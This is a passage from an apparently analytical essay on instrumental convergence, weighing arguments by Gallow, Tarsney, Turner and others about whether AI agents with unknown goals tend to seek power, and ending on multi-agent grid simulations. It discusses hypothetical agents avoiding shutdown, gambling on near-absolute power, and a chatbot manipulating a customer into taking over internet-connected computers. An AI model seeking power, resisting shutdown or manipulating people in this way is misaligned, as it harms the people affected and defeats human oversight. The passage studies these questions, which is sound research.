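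Suppose half of all agents want the number to end as close as possible to some target, and the other half want it to end as far as possible from some target. The targets are spread evenly between −100 and 100. For any target, the agents that want the number near it and those that want it far away have opposite preferences between any two final numbers. So for any two plans with different results, as many agents prefer the first as prefer the second.

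Even so, 93 per cent of agents improve their technology first. Those that want to be far from their target all do this, because either 80 or −80 is further away than any number they could reach with small edits. Among those that want to be close, only the 14 per cent whose targets are between 0.5 and 14.5 away from zero do better with small edits.

These goals meet Gallow's conditions of equal expectation and symmetry, but not independence, because an agent that wants the number to end at 80 will usually prefer 60 to 0. If we make the values of the nineteen possible final numbers independent and identically distributed, only 9 agents in 19, or 47 per cent, improve first. Larger edits let the agent go further, but that doesn't help when the values of nearby numbers are unrelated.

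The share of agents that improve first falls again if they care about every move along the way. Of the 768 possible sequences of moves, 256 begin by improving. If each sequence has its own independent value from the same distribution, exactly one agent in three improves first. Choosing at random among the three possible first moves (improve, raise or lower) would give the same share.

Proposition 3 holds in all three versions, so we can't use it to predict whether agents will converge on the first step. But it limits what we can conclude if they do. Of the agents that improve their technology, as many prefer ending at 80 over −80 as prefer −80 over 80, so someone who correctly predicted the first move still couldn't predict which way the number would go.

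## Does the answer depend on how the situation is described?

In the example where agents could improve their technology, the share who did so fell from 93 per cent to a third as their goals took more detail into account, although the moves and the rules stayed the same. The same thing happens in the junction map example.

Suppose a traveller who reaches A can then sit, pace or hum, and cares which of these it does. Three histories now begin on the left road, and three still begin on the right, ending at B, C and D. If the values of all six are independent draws from the same distribution, each history is equally likely to be the favourite, so half of travellers go to the junction, instead of three quarters. The roads and prizes are the same as before, and only our list of separate outcomes has changed.

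The advantage returns if travellers can also sit, pace or hum at the other three prizes, because 9 of the 12 histories then begin on the right road. In general, if *l* histories begin on the left road and *r* on the right, the junction's share is *r*/(*l* + *r*).

### A log of every action

That repair gives every traveller one chance to idle, no matter when they arrive. If we count histories up to a fixed date instead, the advantage disappears again. A traveller who reaches A on the first day can spend the second day sitting, pacing or humming, while a traveller at the junction has to spend it walking on to B, C or D. Each road has therefore led to three histories by the end of the second day. After that, everyone idles in one of three ways each day, so each road has nine histories after the third day, 27 after the fourth, and so on, and its share is 1 in 2 at every date.

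The LessWrong user ofer raised the general form of this problem against Turner's results. Turner replied in the post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, which is on his own site as *MDPs are not subjective*. Turner quotes ofer's example of a student who writes about every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, because the blog would differ.

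We can add a log like this to any model. If every state offers the same number of actions and nothing happens by chance, the result is an evenly branching tree whose paths never rejoin. The tree ahead of every state then has the same shape, so if rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution for every state, all states have equal POWER. This is strictly true of a tree that never ends. If the log stops at some date, states reached at the same time still have equal POWER. The symmetry theorem gives no reason to favour either action at a fork, because the options after one are a copy of the options after the other.

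ofer and Turner agree on this mathematics but draw different conclusions from it. ofer finds it absurd that adding a notebook nobody reads could stop agents from wanting money or control. The fault must therefore lie in giving every state an independent random reward. On this view we should weight goals by how likely we are to meet an AI system that has them, which ofer thinks means giving more weight to goals with short descriptions.

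Turner accepts that most reward functions over the logged states favour no particular action, but he points out that this is a new population of goals. If we carry the random goals over from the original model to the logged one, none of them depends on the log, so the agents behave as they did before. On the junction map, a traveller who cares only about prizes still goes right 3 times in 4, whether or not someone records its humming. A reward function that can depend on the log can reward any sequence of actions, for example by giving a reward of 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise, so it is unsurprising that most of these goals have nothing in common.

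### Who decides what the states are?

If we could describe the situation however we liked, we could get any answer. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost when the agent is patient, because death leads to a single "game over" state. Turner imagines a critic who claims that this state is actually 5 googolplex different states that look alike. He says that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately, because death would offer so many choices.

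He calls the claim "both falsifiable and false". When engineers build an agent, they decide what it observes and which actions it can take. Those decisions, together with how the environment works, determine both the model and which reward functions anyone can specify. So nobody can reward an agent for reaching one of 5 googolplex endings that its inputs don't distinguish.

Another commenter replied that the subjectivity had only moved to the choice of inputs. We could describe Pac-Man with just three states: the start, the ghost, and survival. Going right, away from the ghost, would then lead to one final state, just as going left does, so avoiding the ghost would no longer have an advantage. This commenter thought practical pressures would rule out the extremes, since very coarse models perform badly and very fine ones are unwieldy. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) had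 called extracting the right states from raw observations "an art performed by human designers".

Turner said that the prediction involves no subjective choice once we have settled how the environment works, which architectures we expect, and which rewards we expect given each architecture. He did not claim that there was one correct architecture. He thought it plausible, but did not yet assert, that the choice of architecture would make little difference in practice.

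This answer works well for Pac-Man but is much less reassuring for an agent that acts in the open world. ofer observes that a world can contain a log of its past without anyone adding one. If physics is deterministic and reversible, the exact position of every atom determines everything that happened earlier, including the agent's actions, except where two actions would have had identical effects. A robot with a camera, a clock and a long memory might likewise have different inputs after almost every different history. By Turner's own rule, the correct model for such a robot would be close to an evenly branching tree, so any convergence would have to come from the goals.

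Turner and ofer came closest to this point when discussing a chatbot that sells things. In the example, the chatbot's state is the whole text so far, and it can keep adding text even after the customer closes the browser window. Turner says there is no convergence here, because nothing that happens in the world expands or restricts the chatbot's ability to write. ofer replies that a chatbot rewarded for the customer's payments might do best to write a message that manipulates the customer into starting a process that takes over most internet-connected computers, so that nobody can interfere. Turner answers that this describes one goal, whereas convergence is a claim about most goals. Both seem right, since ofer is thinking of the goals people would give a chatbot and Turner of all the goals that could be defined over its text.

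### Death is different from boredom

The tree stops branching evenly if the agent can lose its influence over the world. Suppose an agent has three actions at each of ten steps, and one of them shuts it down for good. In a deterministic world only one history follows a shutdown, so immediate shutdown leads to one of 2,047 possible histories. If the agent values each history independently, it shuts down at once about 0.05 per cent of the time. If we described the outcomes only as "shut down" and "still running", the figure would be one half.

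So a finer description weakens the case for going to the junction but strengthens the case for staying switched on. Turner made a related objection to ofer's log, which keeps recording the agent's actions even after someone has blown the agent up. A security camera would not do this, because a destroyed agent takes no actions. ofer replied that we could imagine a robot locked in a small box, where its movements affect nothing outside. If we count histories, this robot has as many options as one that is free to roam the planet. Most people would say it has lost nearly all its power, but that assumes its goal concerns something outside the box.

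### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow calls a decision "grand world" if no outcome can follow from two different acts, a term he adapts from the statistician Leonard Savage. He calls a decision "small world" if the same outcome can follow from more than one act, which means the description of outcomes omits at least which act the agent chose. He notes that many formal studies of convergence, including those of Turner and colleagues and of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, start from small worlds.

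Gallow prefers grand worlds because real agents can care about what they do as well as the results, and a small-world model excludes such preferences from the start.

Adding a free path from the junction to A shows the difference. In the small-world version, arriving at A by either road is the same outcome, so nobody does worse by going right, and three travellers in four do strictly better. In the grand-world version, the outcome includes the choice of road, so reaching A directly and reaching it through the junction are separate outcomes with independent values. That makes five outcomes, and one traveller in five prefers to go left while the other four prefer to go right.

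That loss is modest, and it doesn't occur in the original junction map. Each prize there lies beyond only one road, so the map already meets Gallow's definition of a grand world, and the share is still 3 in 4. The advantage disappears when the description also separates the histories that follow each choice, until there are as many on one side as on the other.

Gallow's own results also depend on how outcomes are described. In "Take or Wait?", he stipulates that an outcome includes only the player's choices and the prize it receives. With ten prizes, nine players in ten then wait on the first day. Suppose an outcome also includes how the player spends each day after taking its prize, and there are two ways to spend a day. A player who takes the first prize has nine days left, and so 512 possible histories. One who takes the second has 256, and so on down to one for the last prize. Of the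 1,023 histories, 511 begin with waiting, so the share of players who wait falls from 90 per cent to just under 50.

Gallow may stipulate what his outcomes include. But he prefers grand worlds because an agent might care about how it spends its time, and that reason applies equally to the player's days after the game. Leaving those days out assumes that the player doesn't care how it spends them.

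### Do goals distinguish between ways of idling?

Most goals people would think to name ignore such details. Someone who wants to sail around the world, cure a disease or collect stamps does not have strong, unrelated feelings about every possible sequence of fidgets. Turner argues that we should expect convergence in practice because the goals we might want to give an agent are structured, rather than randomly selected preferences over sequences of actions.

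If we draw a separate value for every history from a continuous distribution, the probability of getting a goal that ignores idling is zero, because two independent draws never match. Independent values are therefore a poor way to represent uncertainty about whether an agent cares about idling, since they make it certain that the agent does, and that it cares as much about idling as about prizes.

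Any behaviour can also be described as maximising some goal over histories. Turner cites the example of a robot that only twitches, which can be described as perfectly maximising a goal that gives 1 to histories in which it twitches and 0 to the rest. Odd behaviour is harder to produce with a goal that depends only on the present state. Turner challenged ofer to write such a goal for Pac-Man that would make a patient agent begin by circling the level counterclockwise. These goals provably exist, but they seem hard to specify.

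On the other side, the goals we can easily name are a sample of what humans care about, and Gallow's agent might want something "too cognitively alien to be described in English". Believers in the orthogonality thesis use the breadth of possible goals to argue that a machine's values are unlikely to match ours, so they need a reason if they then consider only familiar kinds of goals.

Simplicity might be that reason, since a goal that treats every history separately takes an enormous amount of information to write down. Turner was not convinced that this would do what ofer wanted, because many simple goals also depend on past actions, such as "always take the action whose name comes first in the alphabet." Requiring simplicity certainly excludes the typical random goal over histories, but whether the remaining goals mostly concern prizes depends partly on the language in which we measure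 simplicity.

Goals needn't ignore idling completely for most travellers to go to the junction. Suppose a traveller's value for each prize is normally distributed, and it adds a small, independent taste for each way of idling that varies only a tenth as much. If it can idle in three ways on each of ten days at A, and on each of nine days at the other prizes, about 74 per cent still go to the junction. Every traveller can find a pleasant way to idle wherever it settles, so the prizes decide where it goes. The same small taste makes more difference if A offers far more ways of idling than the other prizes. With a million ways at A and only one at each other prize, the junction's share falls to about 61 per cent.

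### Similar outcomes, similar values

The previous calculation drops Gallow's assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Two readers of his draft suggested drawing goals from a Gaussian process instead, which is a way of choosing a random function that can make its values at neighbouring points similar. Gallow asked in reply which distribution he should use. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of, to be charitable to the thesis. One critic answered that the only distribution that isn't arbitrary is the one that training produces.

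Dropping independence doesn't consistently help either side. If B, C and D are three flavours of ice cream and A is a bicycle, travellers who like B will usually also like C and D. In the extreme case they value all three identically, so the junction offers only one real alternative to A, and its share falls to a half. But the same reasoning applies to the three histories in which the traveller reaches A and then sits, paces or hums. If travellers value those alike, they count as one outcome, and the junction's share returns to 3 in 4.

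The table shows the cases in between, for normally distributed values. A correlation of 0 means values within the group are independent, and 1 means they are identical.

| Correlation within the group | Junction's share if B, C and D are the similar group, and A is one outcome | Junction's share if the three histories at A are the similar group, and B, C and D are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
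| 0.5 | 67% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |

If all four prizes are equally similar to one another, the share stays at exactly 75 per cent for any correlation below 1, because each is still equally likely to be the favourite. Tarsney's condition on random goals, which concerns only reorderings of the same utilities, allows this but rules out uneven similarity, such as ice cream on one side and a bicycle on the other.

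Uneven similarity between outcomes can also create convergence that counting outcomes would not predict. Among agents with targets, 93 per cent improved their technology, compared with 47 per cent when the values of the final numbers were unrelated. This is because the numbers that small edits could reach were close together, so most agents with targets valued them almost equally, while larger edits could reach numbers that really differed.

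### What the environmental results assume about goals

We can therefore think of an option as a difference that matters to the agent. The environment determines which histories are possible, but not how many of them an agent would regard as the same. Turner and colleagues assign a reward to each state and add up the rewards over time, so two routes through the same states at the same times have the same value. If the states don't record idle movements, this amounts to a strong assumption that no goal depends on them.

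Benson-Tilsen and Soares need a similar assumption. Their agent cares only about the final state of each region, and their main theorem concerns regions the agent is indifferent to. An agent with independent values for every history would not be indifferent to any region, so the theorem would never apply to it. They extend the theorem to agents that care a little about a region, but the extension would apply only if the agent gained enough elsewhere.

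The environment will make most agents take the option-preserving road only if their goals meet three conditions. The agents must care much more about where they end up than about how they get there or pass the time. The places beyond that road must differ from one another in ways the agents care about. And the goals must not particularly favour A, the prize on the other road, because if most agents prefer A, they will go left however many alternatives lie to the right.

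Real goals may well satisfy all three, and the first seems likely for any system people build to bring about results in the world. But we can't infer any of them from not knowing the goal. An observer who can draw the whole map but knows nothing about what the traveller wants has no basis for the figure of 3 in 4.

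## Can situations be ranked by power without knowing the goal?

An observer has to assume a good deal about which goals are common to get the figure of 3 in 4 at the junction. Tarsney assumes much less. Instead of calculating exact shares, he looks for a way to rank positions by power, so that an agent whose goal we don't know is more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions. He finds several such rankings and proves that none can cover every pair of positions.

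### A position as a set of lotteries

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance determines the branch, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes.

A strategy is a contingency plan that may include coin tosses. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls the resulting list a lottery. Each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries. With the prizes listed in the order A, B, C, D, a traveller on the left road of the junction map has only the lottery (1, 0, 0, 0). A traveller at the junction has (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and every mixture of these.

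If there are three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle. The corners are certain outcomes, the centre gives each outcome a 1/3 chance, and a position is a region of the triangle. The region has no holes or dents, because the agent can mix any two lotteries by tossing a coin. A goal amounts to a direction across the triangle, and the agent wants the lottery in the region furthest in that direction.

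The chances are fixed and the agent's utilities never change, so the plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. Gallow's distinction between resolute and sophisticated agents therefore makes no difference here.

Tarsney requires reorderings of the same utilities to be equally likely, and sets two more conditions for random goals. Every region of possible utility assignments with nonzero volume must have nonzero probability, so that the observer rules out no kind of goal in advance. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero, since such an agent would have no goal.

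Tarsney doesn't share Gallow's requirements that the values be independent and symmetrical around an average. He is stricter in one respect, since Gallow allows some outcomes' values to vary more than others'. But Tarsney's results are meant to hold for every distribution that meets his conditions, so the observer doesn't have to pick one.

### Three grades of convergence

Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, and tosses a coin if it values them equally. Tarsney calls a ranking of positions

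- weakly convergent if an agent with a random goal is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower,
- strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and
- absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

Strict convergence can hold with a share of 50.1 per cent. All three definitions also concern a choice between two options, and we can't simply extend them to choices among more than two, as Gallow's uncertain act showed.

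Tarsney then defines four ways for one position to outrank another. A permuted copy of a position is the same set of lotteries with the outcomes' labels reshuffled.

| Relation | The higher-ranked position | Convergence, according to Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | offers every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | surrounds the other on all sides | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | includes a permuted copy of the other | Weak |
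| Permuted interiority | surrounds a permuted copy of the other | Strict |

### Having more options, and having more of everything

The junction map with a free path to A is a case of inclusion, in which nobody does worse by going right and some do better.

The same holds whenever one region of the triangle contains a smaller one. Because the smaller region is convex, any lottery found only in the larger region lies further out in some direction than every lottery in the smaller one. Agents whose goals point roughly in that direction prefer the larger position, and Tarsney's conditions guarantee some chance of such a goal. No agent prefers the smaller position, so convergence is strict, though it may be slight if few goals point that way.

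If the smaller position lies in the interior of the larger one, every agent with a goal does strictly better in the larger one. The larger position contains every lottery close to the agent's favourite in the smaller position, including one that moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can work this way, because they raise an agent's chances of success whatever it is trying to do. Suppose an agent has a 1/3 chance of each of three outcomes, and a computer would let it move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that likes the first outcome best and the third least would use the computer to raise the probability of the first from 0.33 to 0.43 and lower that of the third from 0.33 to 0.23. An agent with the opposite preferences would do the reverse, so both would want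 the computer.

They would also run a risk to get it. Let us give each agent's best outcome the value 1, its worst 0 and its middle one *m*. Without the computer, the agent expects (1 + *m*)/3, and with it 0.1 more. If trying to get the computer carries a probability *p* of ending in the agent's worst outcome, it should try as long as

*p* < 0.1 / ((1 + *m*)/3 + 0.1).

The limit is 23 per cent when *m* = 0 and 13 per cent when *m* = 1, so any of these agents would accept a 13 per cent risk of its worst outcome, whatever its goal.

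This result is much stronger than anything we could get from the junction map, but its condition is hard to meet. If an agent can rule out even one outcome, its position touches the edge of the triangle, and no other position can surround it. This applies to an agent that can get prize A for certain, so interiority can't rank any position above its own.

### Survival and information

A dead agent has only one lottery, which is whatever will happen without it. Tarsney argues that, "with a modicum of idealization", a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival is then superior by inclusion, and he thinks it is usually superior by interiority too.

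The idealization matters because other people may treat an idle agent differently from a dead one. Interiority also requires every outcome to remain possible after the agent's death. If some outcomes can't happen without the agent's help, only inclusion applies. The argument also covers only cases where the agent gives up nothing to survive. For example, none of the four relations ranks stopping safely against pulling the trigger in Gallow's game of Russian roulette.

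Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and an agent wins or loses by calling heads or tails. If it doesn't look, every strategy gives it a 1/2 chance of winning. If it looks, it can choose any chance of winning from 0 to 1, so an agent that wants to win and one that wants to lose both gain by looking. More generally, free information never takes a lottery away from an agent, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have otherwise. This is close to a theorem I. J. Good published in 1966, which shows that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

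Gallow's agent that gave up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a forecast is not a counterexample, because the forecast depended on what the agent would do. Tarsney's trees cannot include such a predictor, since the chances in them don't depend on the agent's strategy.

The coin example also shows that these results depend on how outcomes are described. Inclusion and interiority can rank two options only if the options share some outcomes, which never happens in a grand world. Suppose we count winning after looking and winning without looking as different outcomes, and do the same for losing. If the values agents assign to these four outcomes are independent and uniform, only 71 per cent of agents look, because some dislike the outcomes that involve looking.

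Tarsney accepts that preferences about acts would rule out absolute convergence, since an agent might detest any particular act. He expects weaker grades of convergence to survive, because if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. The coin example fits this expectation, since a majority still look at the coin.

### Is it trivial that power is useful?

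Gallow objects that we can define "power" so that its usefulness follows from the definition. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then more of it is useful. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same way if you give up nothing to get them, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will spend their time on either. Gallow adds that power in this sense depends on the agent's ends, so we can't tell what it would look like without knowing them.

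Tarsney replies that his relations, unlike the definition Gallow criticises, don't refer to the agent's particular ends. He concedes that the proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but gives two reasons to take the results seriously. First, they imply that an agent may accept some sacrifice or risk for a position that is superior by inclusion, and will accept a small enough sacrifice or risk for one that is superior by interiority. Second, the relations seem to cover survival, information and resources, which other writers have defended one at a time.

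This answers the complaint for interiority but not for inclusion. A free box of candles also adds lotteries, so it makes a position superior by inclusion, and the few agents who want candles will give up something to get them. Interiority separates money from candles, because candles can't raise the chance of whatever an agent happens to want. It remains open whether any real resource meets the interiority condition, and Tarsney grants that real options will rarely, if ever, stand in either relation. He compares his results to theorems about infinitely repeated games, which are informative even though no real game goes on forever.

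Thorstad's worry about Turner and colleagues' definition also applies here. An agent that seeks a better position to achieve its goals may want to save the whales. We can't tell whether its power would harm anyone until we know how the agent would use it.

### Options that differ only in name

Inclusion doesn't cover the original junction map, because A lies only beyond the left road. But if we swap A and B, the lottery on the left becomes one of the lotteries at the junction. Tarsney argues that if we want to predict choices without knowing the goal, a position's power shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes it offers. This leads him to the two permuted relations.

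Permuted inclusion guarantees only that agents are at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position. In Tarsney's example, going up gives the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which swaps the first two probabilities, and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Agents who prefer the first outcome to the second go up, and those who prefer the second go down, so the split is even. The extra lottery doesn't change the split because it is useful only to agents who would have gone down anyway.

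The junction's share of 3/4 shows that a particular case can be much more favourable than this general guarantee.

Permuted interiority gives strict convergence because a position that surrounds the permuted copy of the original is better than the copy for every goal, so agents who only slightly preferred the original to the copy now choose the surrounding position. The convergence isn't absolute, because some agents have stronger preferences. If the original is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the higher-ranked position is a small region around (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), agents who much prefer the first outcome to the second will still choose the original.

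However, Tarsney's proofs for the permuted relations need one more restriction. They assume that a random goal is as likely to favour a position over its permuted copy as the copy over the position. This is true if the permutation swaps outcomes in pairs, but it can fail if three outcomes change places in a circle. Consider the lotteries X = (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and Y = (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), and agents for whom one outcome is worth 1 and the other two are worth almost nothing:

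| The agent's one good outcome | Chance of getting it from X | Chance of getting it from Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Third | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If nearly all agents are of this kind, about two in three will choose Y. But X is a permuted copy of Y, so permuted inclusion implies that at least half will choose X. Permuted interiority has the same problem. If the agent could adjust X very slightly in every direction, X would be part of a position that outranks Y, yet about two in three would still choose Y.

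Turner and colleagues avoid the difficulty by allowing only swaps in pairs. Tarsney's two results hold under the same restriction, and his own examples already use swaps.

### A veto or a boost

Tarsney's impossibility result concerns two positions that no ranking can order correctly for every population of agents. With three outcomes, an agent in the veto position rules out one and has an even chance of each of the others, for example (1/2, 1/2, 0). An agent in the boost position picks one of the three to favour and gets a lottery such as (3/5, 1/5, 1/5).

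An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 will veto the third and expect 1, but it can expect only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 from the boost. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 1/2 from the veto and 3/5 from the boost. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent easy to please and the second hard to please.

Both populations treat the three outcomes alike, and mixing in a tiny share of other goals is enough to satisfy the rest of Tarsney's conditions. Nearly all of the hard-to-please agents will choose the boost, and nearly all of the easy-to-please agents will choose the veto. Whichever position we rank higher, nearly all of one population will choose the other position, so no ranking that covers every pair of positions can be even weakly convergent.

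The choice between the veto and the boost depends only on whether the agent's middle outcome is more than a third of the way in value from its worst to its best, so that is all the observer would need to know. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *m*, the veto is worth (1 + *m*)/2 and the boost (3 + *m*)/5, so the veto is better when *m* is above 1/3.

With independent uniform values, *m* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and two agents in three choose the veto. Gallow's conditions are enough to guarantee that at least half of agents choose the veto, because reversing a goal turns *m* into 1 − *m*, so values above 1/2 are as likely as values below it. This assumes that hard-to-please agents are no more common than easy-to-please ones, which someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal doesn't know.

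A numerical measure of power always gives an answer, but the answer depends on a similar assumption. Tarsney considers averaging, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. This gives 0.69 for the veto and 0.65 for the boost. POWER with uniform values also favours the veto, by 0.625 to 0.6. If we average over hard-to-please agents instead, the boost scores higher, by 0.6 to 0.5.

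Two proposals for AI systems that protect human power rely on measures of power that don't assume a particular goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) requires a measure that doesn't depend on how the goals are labeled and that rises with a person's ability to reach any of them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) includes a preference for reliability, under which power increases when some probability of success moves from a goal the person is less likely to reach to one they are more likely to reach.

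Suppose we treat every single outcome and every pair of outcomes as a goal. Replacing the boost with the veto lowers the chance of each single outcome from 3/5 to 1/2 and raises the chance of each pair from 4/5 to 1. By this measure the veto gives a person more power, although someone who cares about a single outcome is worse off with it. This may be a reasonable way to judge which human abilities to protect, but using it to predict what an agent will choose would mean guessing the agent's goals.

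Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, accepts that a ranking without assumptions about goals will be incomplete. He counts one position as at least as powerful as another if it offers every future the other does, or equivalently, if every goal can be achieved at least as well from it. Someone wealthy but housebound and someone poor but mobile may be unranked, since each can do things the other can't. Numerical measures that respect this ordering can disagree only about the pairs it leaves unranked.

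### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney concludes that how much we can predict depends on the agent's environment. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can get its favourite outcome, so no goal ranks any other position higher. Nobody will have absolute power, but small changes in the probabilities of outcomes an agent can choose between change its expected utility only slightly. A position that let an agent bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would therefore be nearly as attractive, and both easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents would want it.

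How much risk agents would take to gain near-absolute power depends on what they already have. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in the agent's worst outcome, worth 0. Suppose also that there are so many outcomes that the best is worth nearly 1. The agent tries if *s* is greater than the value of its present position. If that position is the best of *k* places with independent uniform values, the share of agents who try is *s* to the power *k*.

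- An agent that has had no choice so far (*k* = 1) will try half the time if its chance of success is one half.
- Of the agents that have already chosen among nine places, 91 per cent will try if the chance is 99 per cent, and 39 per cent if it is 90 per cent.
- If the chance is only one half, just 1 in 512 of these agents will try.

The last figure depends heavily on how bad failure is. If failure leads to an outcome with a random value instead of the worst one, about 20 per cent of these agents will try.

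Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many agents, much like the present human one, where even the strongest can't expect to get close to absolute power. Seeking power there is usually dangerous and rules out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. A head of government can influence far more than a private citizen but can't have the citizen's anonymity, so neither position offers every option the other does. If most choices are like this, we can predict little about what agents will do from knowing that they tend to prefer more powerful positions.

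In a reply to critics of their paper on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Gallow and Tarsney and say it is unsettled how strong convergence arguments are. They suggest that we can strengthen these arguments by assuming more about the environment. For example, people might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. In the calculation above, this would lower the value of the agent's present position, so it would gamble on power at a smaller chance of success. An agent that expected only 0.1 from its present position would gamble on near-absolute power if its chance of success were above one in ten.

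## What changes when other agents share the environment?

Besides making an agent's present position worse, other agents can make power easy to come by, or unnecessary.

Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them has absolute power in Tarsney's sense, because each could get any pizza ordered just by suggesting it. One person having this power doesn't reduce anyone else's. Two people could not use it at the same time to order different pizzas, but that doesn't matter while they all want the same one.

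Tarsney thinks that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, since one agent can then get its way only if the others can't stop it. He leaves open exactly when agents with unknown goals will try to disempower others. At a minimum, they must want incompatible outcomes. Two people who want different toppings have no conflict if they can order two pizzas, but two people with identical tastes can conflict over the last slice because each wants to be the one who eats it.

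Suppose two travellers with independent random goals stand at the fork on the junction map. Each goes right with probability 3/4. If the roads and prizes have room for both, neither affects the other. If each prize can have only one owner, they clash when they share a favourite, which happens 1 time in 4. If the road to the junction lets only one traveller through, they clash whenever both want to go right, which happens 9 times in 16. With nine prizes beyond the junction instead of three, the chance of a clash over prizes falls to 10 per cent, but over the road it rises to 81 per cent.

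Convergence can therefore turn agents with unrelated goals into rivals, but only if one agent's use of the shared means leaves less for the others. Otherwise it can make them partners. At a toll of 0.25, for example, splitting the toll with a companion raises the share of agents who go right from about 50 per cent to about 62 per cent.

### When one agent's gain must be another's loss

Turner and colleagues defined POWER for a single agent. Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended it to one-off games with several players. Each player receives a random goal, which game theorists call its type, and all players then choose their actions independently. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect from its best action, given how the others play, averaged over the goals it might have:

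POWERᵢ = E[maxₐ fᵢ(tᵢ, a)]

Here tᵢ is player i's type, a is one of its actions, and fᵢ is its expected reward, given how the other players behave. For example, someone working on a team project has a lot of POWER if their teammates carry out every request and very little if they sabotage everything.

For example, one player hides a coin showing heads or tails and the other guesses which. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

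| Hider | Guesser | Hider's POWER | Guesser's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows heads | Always says heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always shows heads | Picks at random | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Picks at random | Picks at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row, the guesser wins every round, but the hider could win every round by switching to tails. Both players have the power to win, although only one can win each round.

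Stavrianos and Turner prove that if the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, their POWER adds up to at least c. The total equals c only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where each is already making its best reply to the others. The bound holds because a player's best reply earns at least as much as its actual strategy, so each player's POWER is at least its expected reward, and the expected rewards add up to c.

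Under the theorem's conditions, one agent's gain in POWER must be another's loss. Suppose the guesser can peek at the coin one time in five. If both players make their best replies, the guesser's POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the hider's falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Gaining information by peeking harms nobody when an agent is alone with a coin under a cup. Here it lowers the hider's POWER because rewards have a fixed total and neither player makes mistakes. If players do make mistakes, both can lose POWER at once, as they do between the first and last rows of the table.

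Adam Shimi first thought the result obvious, though he warmed to it after Turner explained that he had expected total POWER to be constant. Daniel Kokotajlo found it odd that players have more total power the worse they all play, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that players who are harder to exploit do leave each other fewer opportunities. The measure seems reasonable as a count of opportunities, including those that exist only because someone else is playing badly.

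Stavrianos calls the tendency for one player's gain in POWER to come at another's expense "power-scarcity". When a reader asked whether it holds in games without a fixed total reward, he said that he and Turner only conjectured it. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, places games on a range from those with a fixed total reward to those in which everyone gets the same reward.

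Identical rewards don't give each player the maximum possible POWER under every way of playing, although Stavrianos suspected they would. Suppose two friends each get 1 from meeting at the first of two cafés, 0.5 from meeting at the second, and nothing from missing each other. If each expects the other at the second café, neither can get more than 0.5 by changing plans alone. Li and Dennis also point out, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, that agents trained only to do well at a joint task can concentrate so much power in one of them that its failure or hostility would ruin the result for all.

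### Two agents on a grid

Most pairs of agents have goals that are neither opposed nor identical. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) simulated such pairs in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, the last post in a three-part LessWrong series.

The earlier posts began with one agent moving around a grid. On a nine-cell grid, its POWER was highest in the centre and lowest in the corners. In a maze, an agent that cared mainly about the next step had the most POWER at the junctions, while one that cared about the distant future had the most near the middle of the maze. The same pattern appeared on a 220-cell grid. Harris thought this might lead to competition, because far-sighted agents would value the same few places.

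He then added a second agent. Agent H stands for a human and agent A for a powerful AI system. The simulation draws a reward function for each and proceeds in three steps:

1. It finds H's best policy on the assumption that A moves at random.
2. It freezes that policy and finds A's best policy against it.
3. It works out how much reward each agent can then expect from every starting position.

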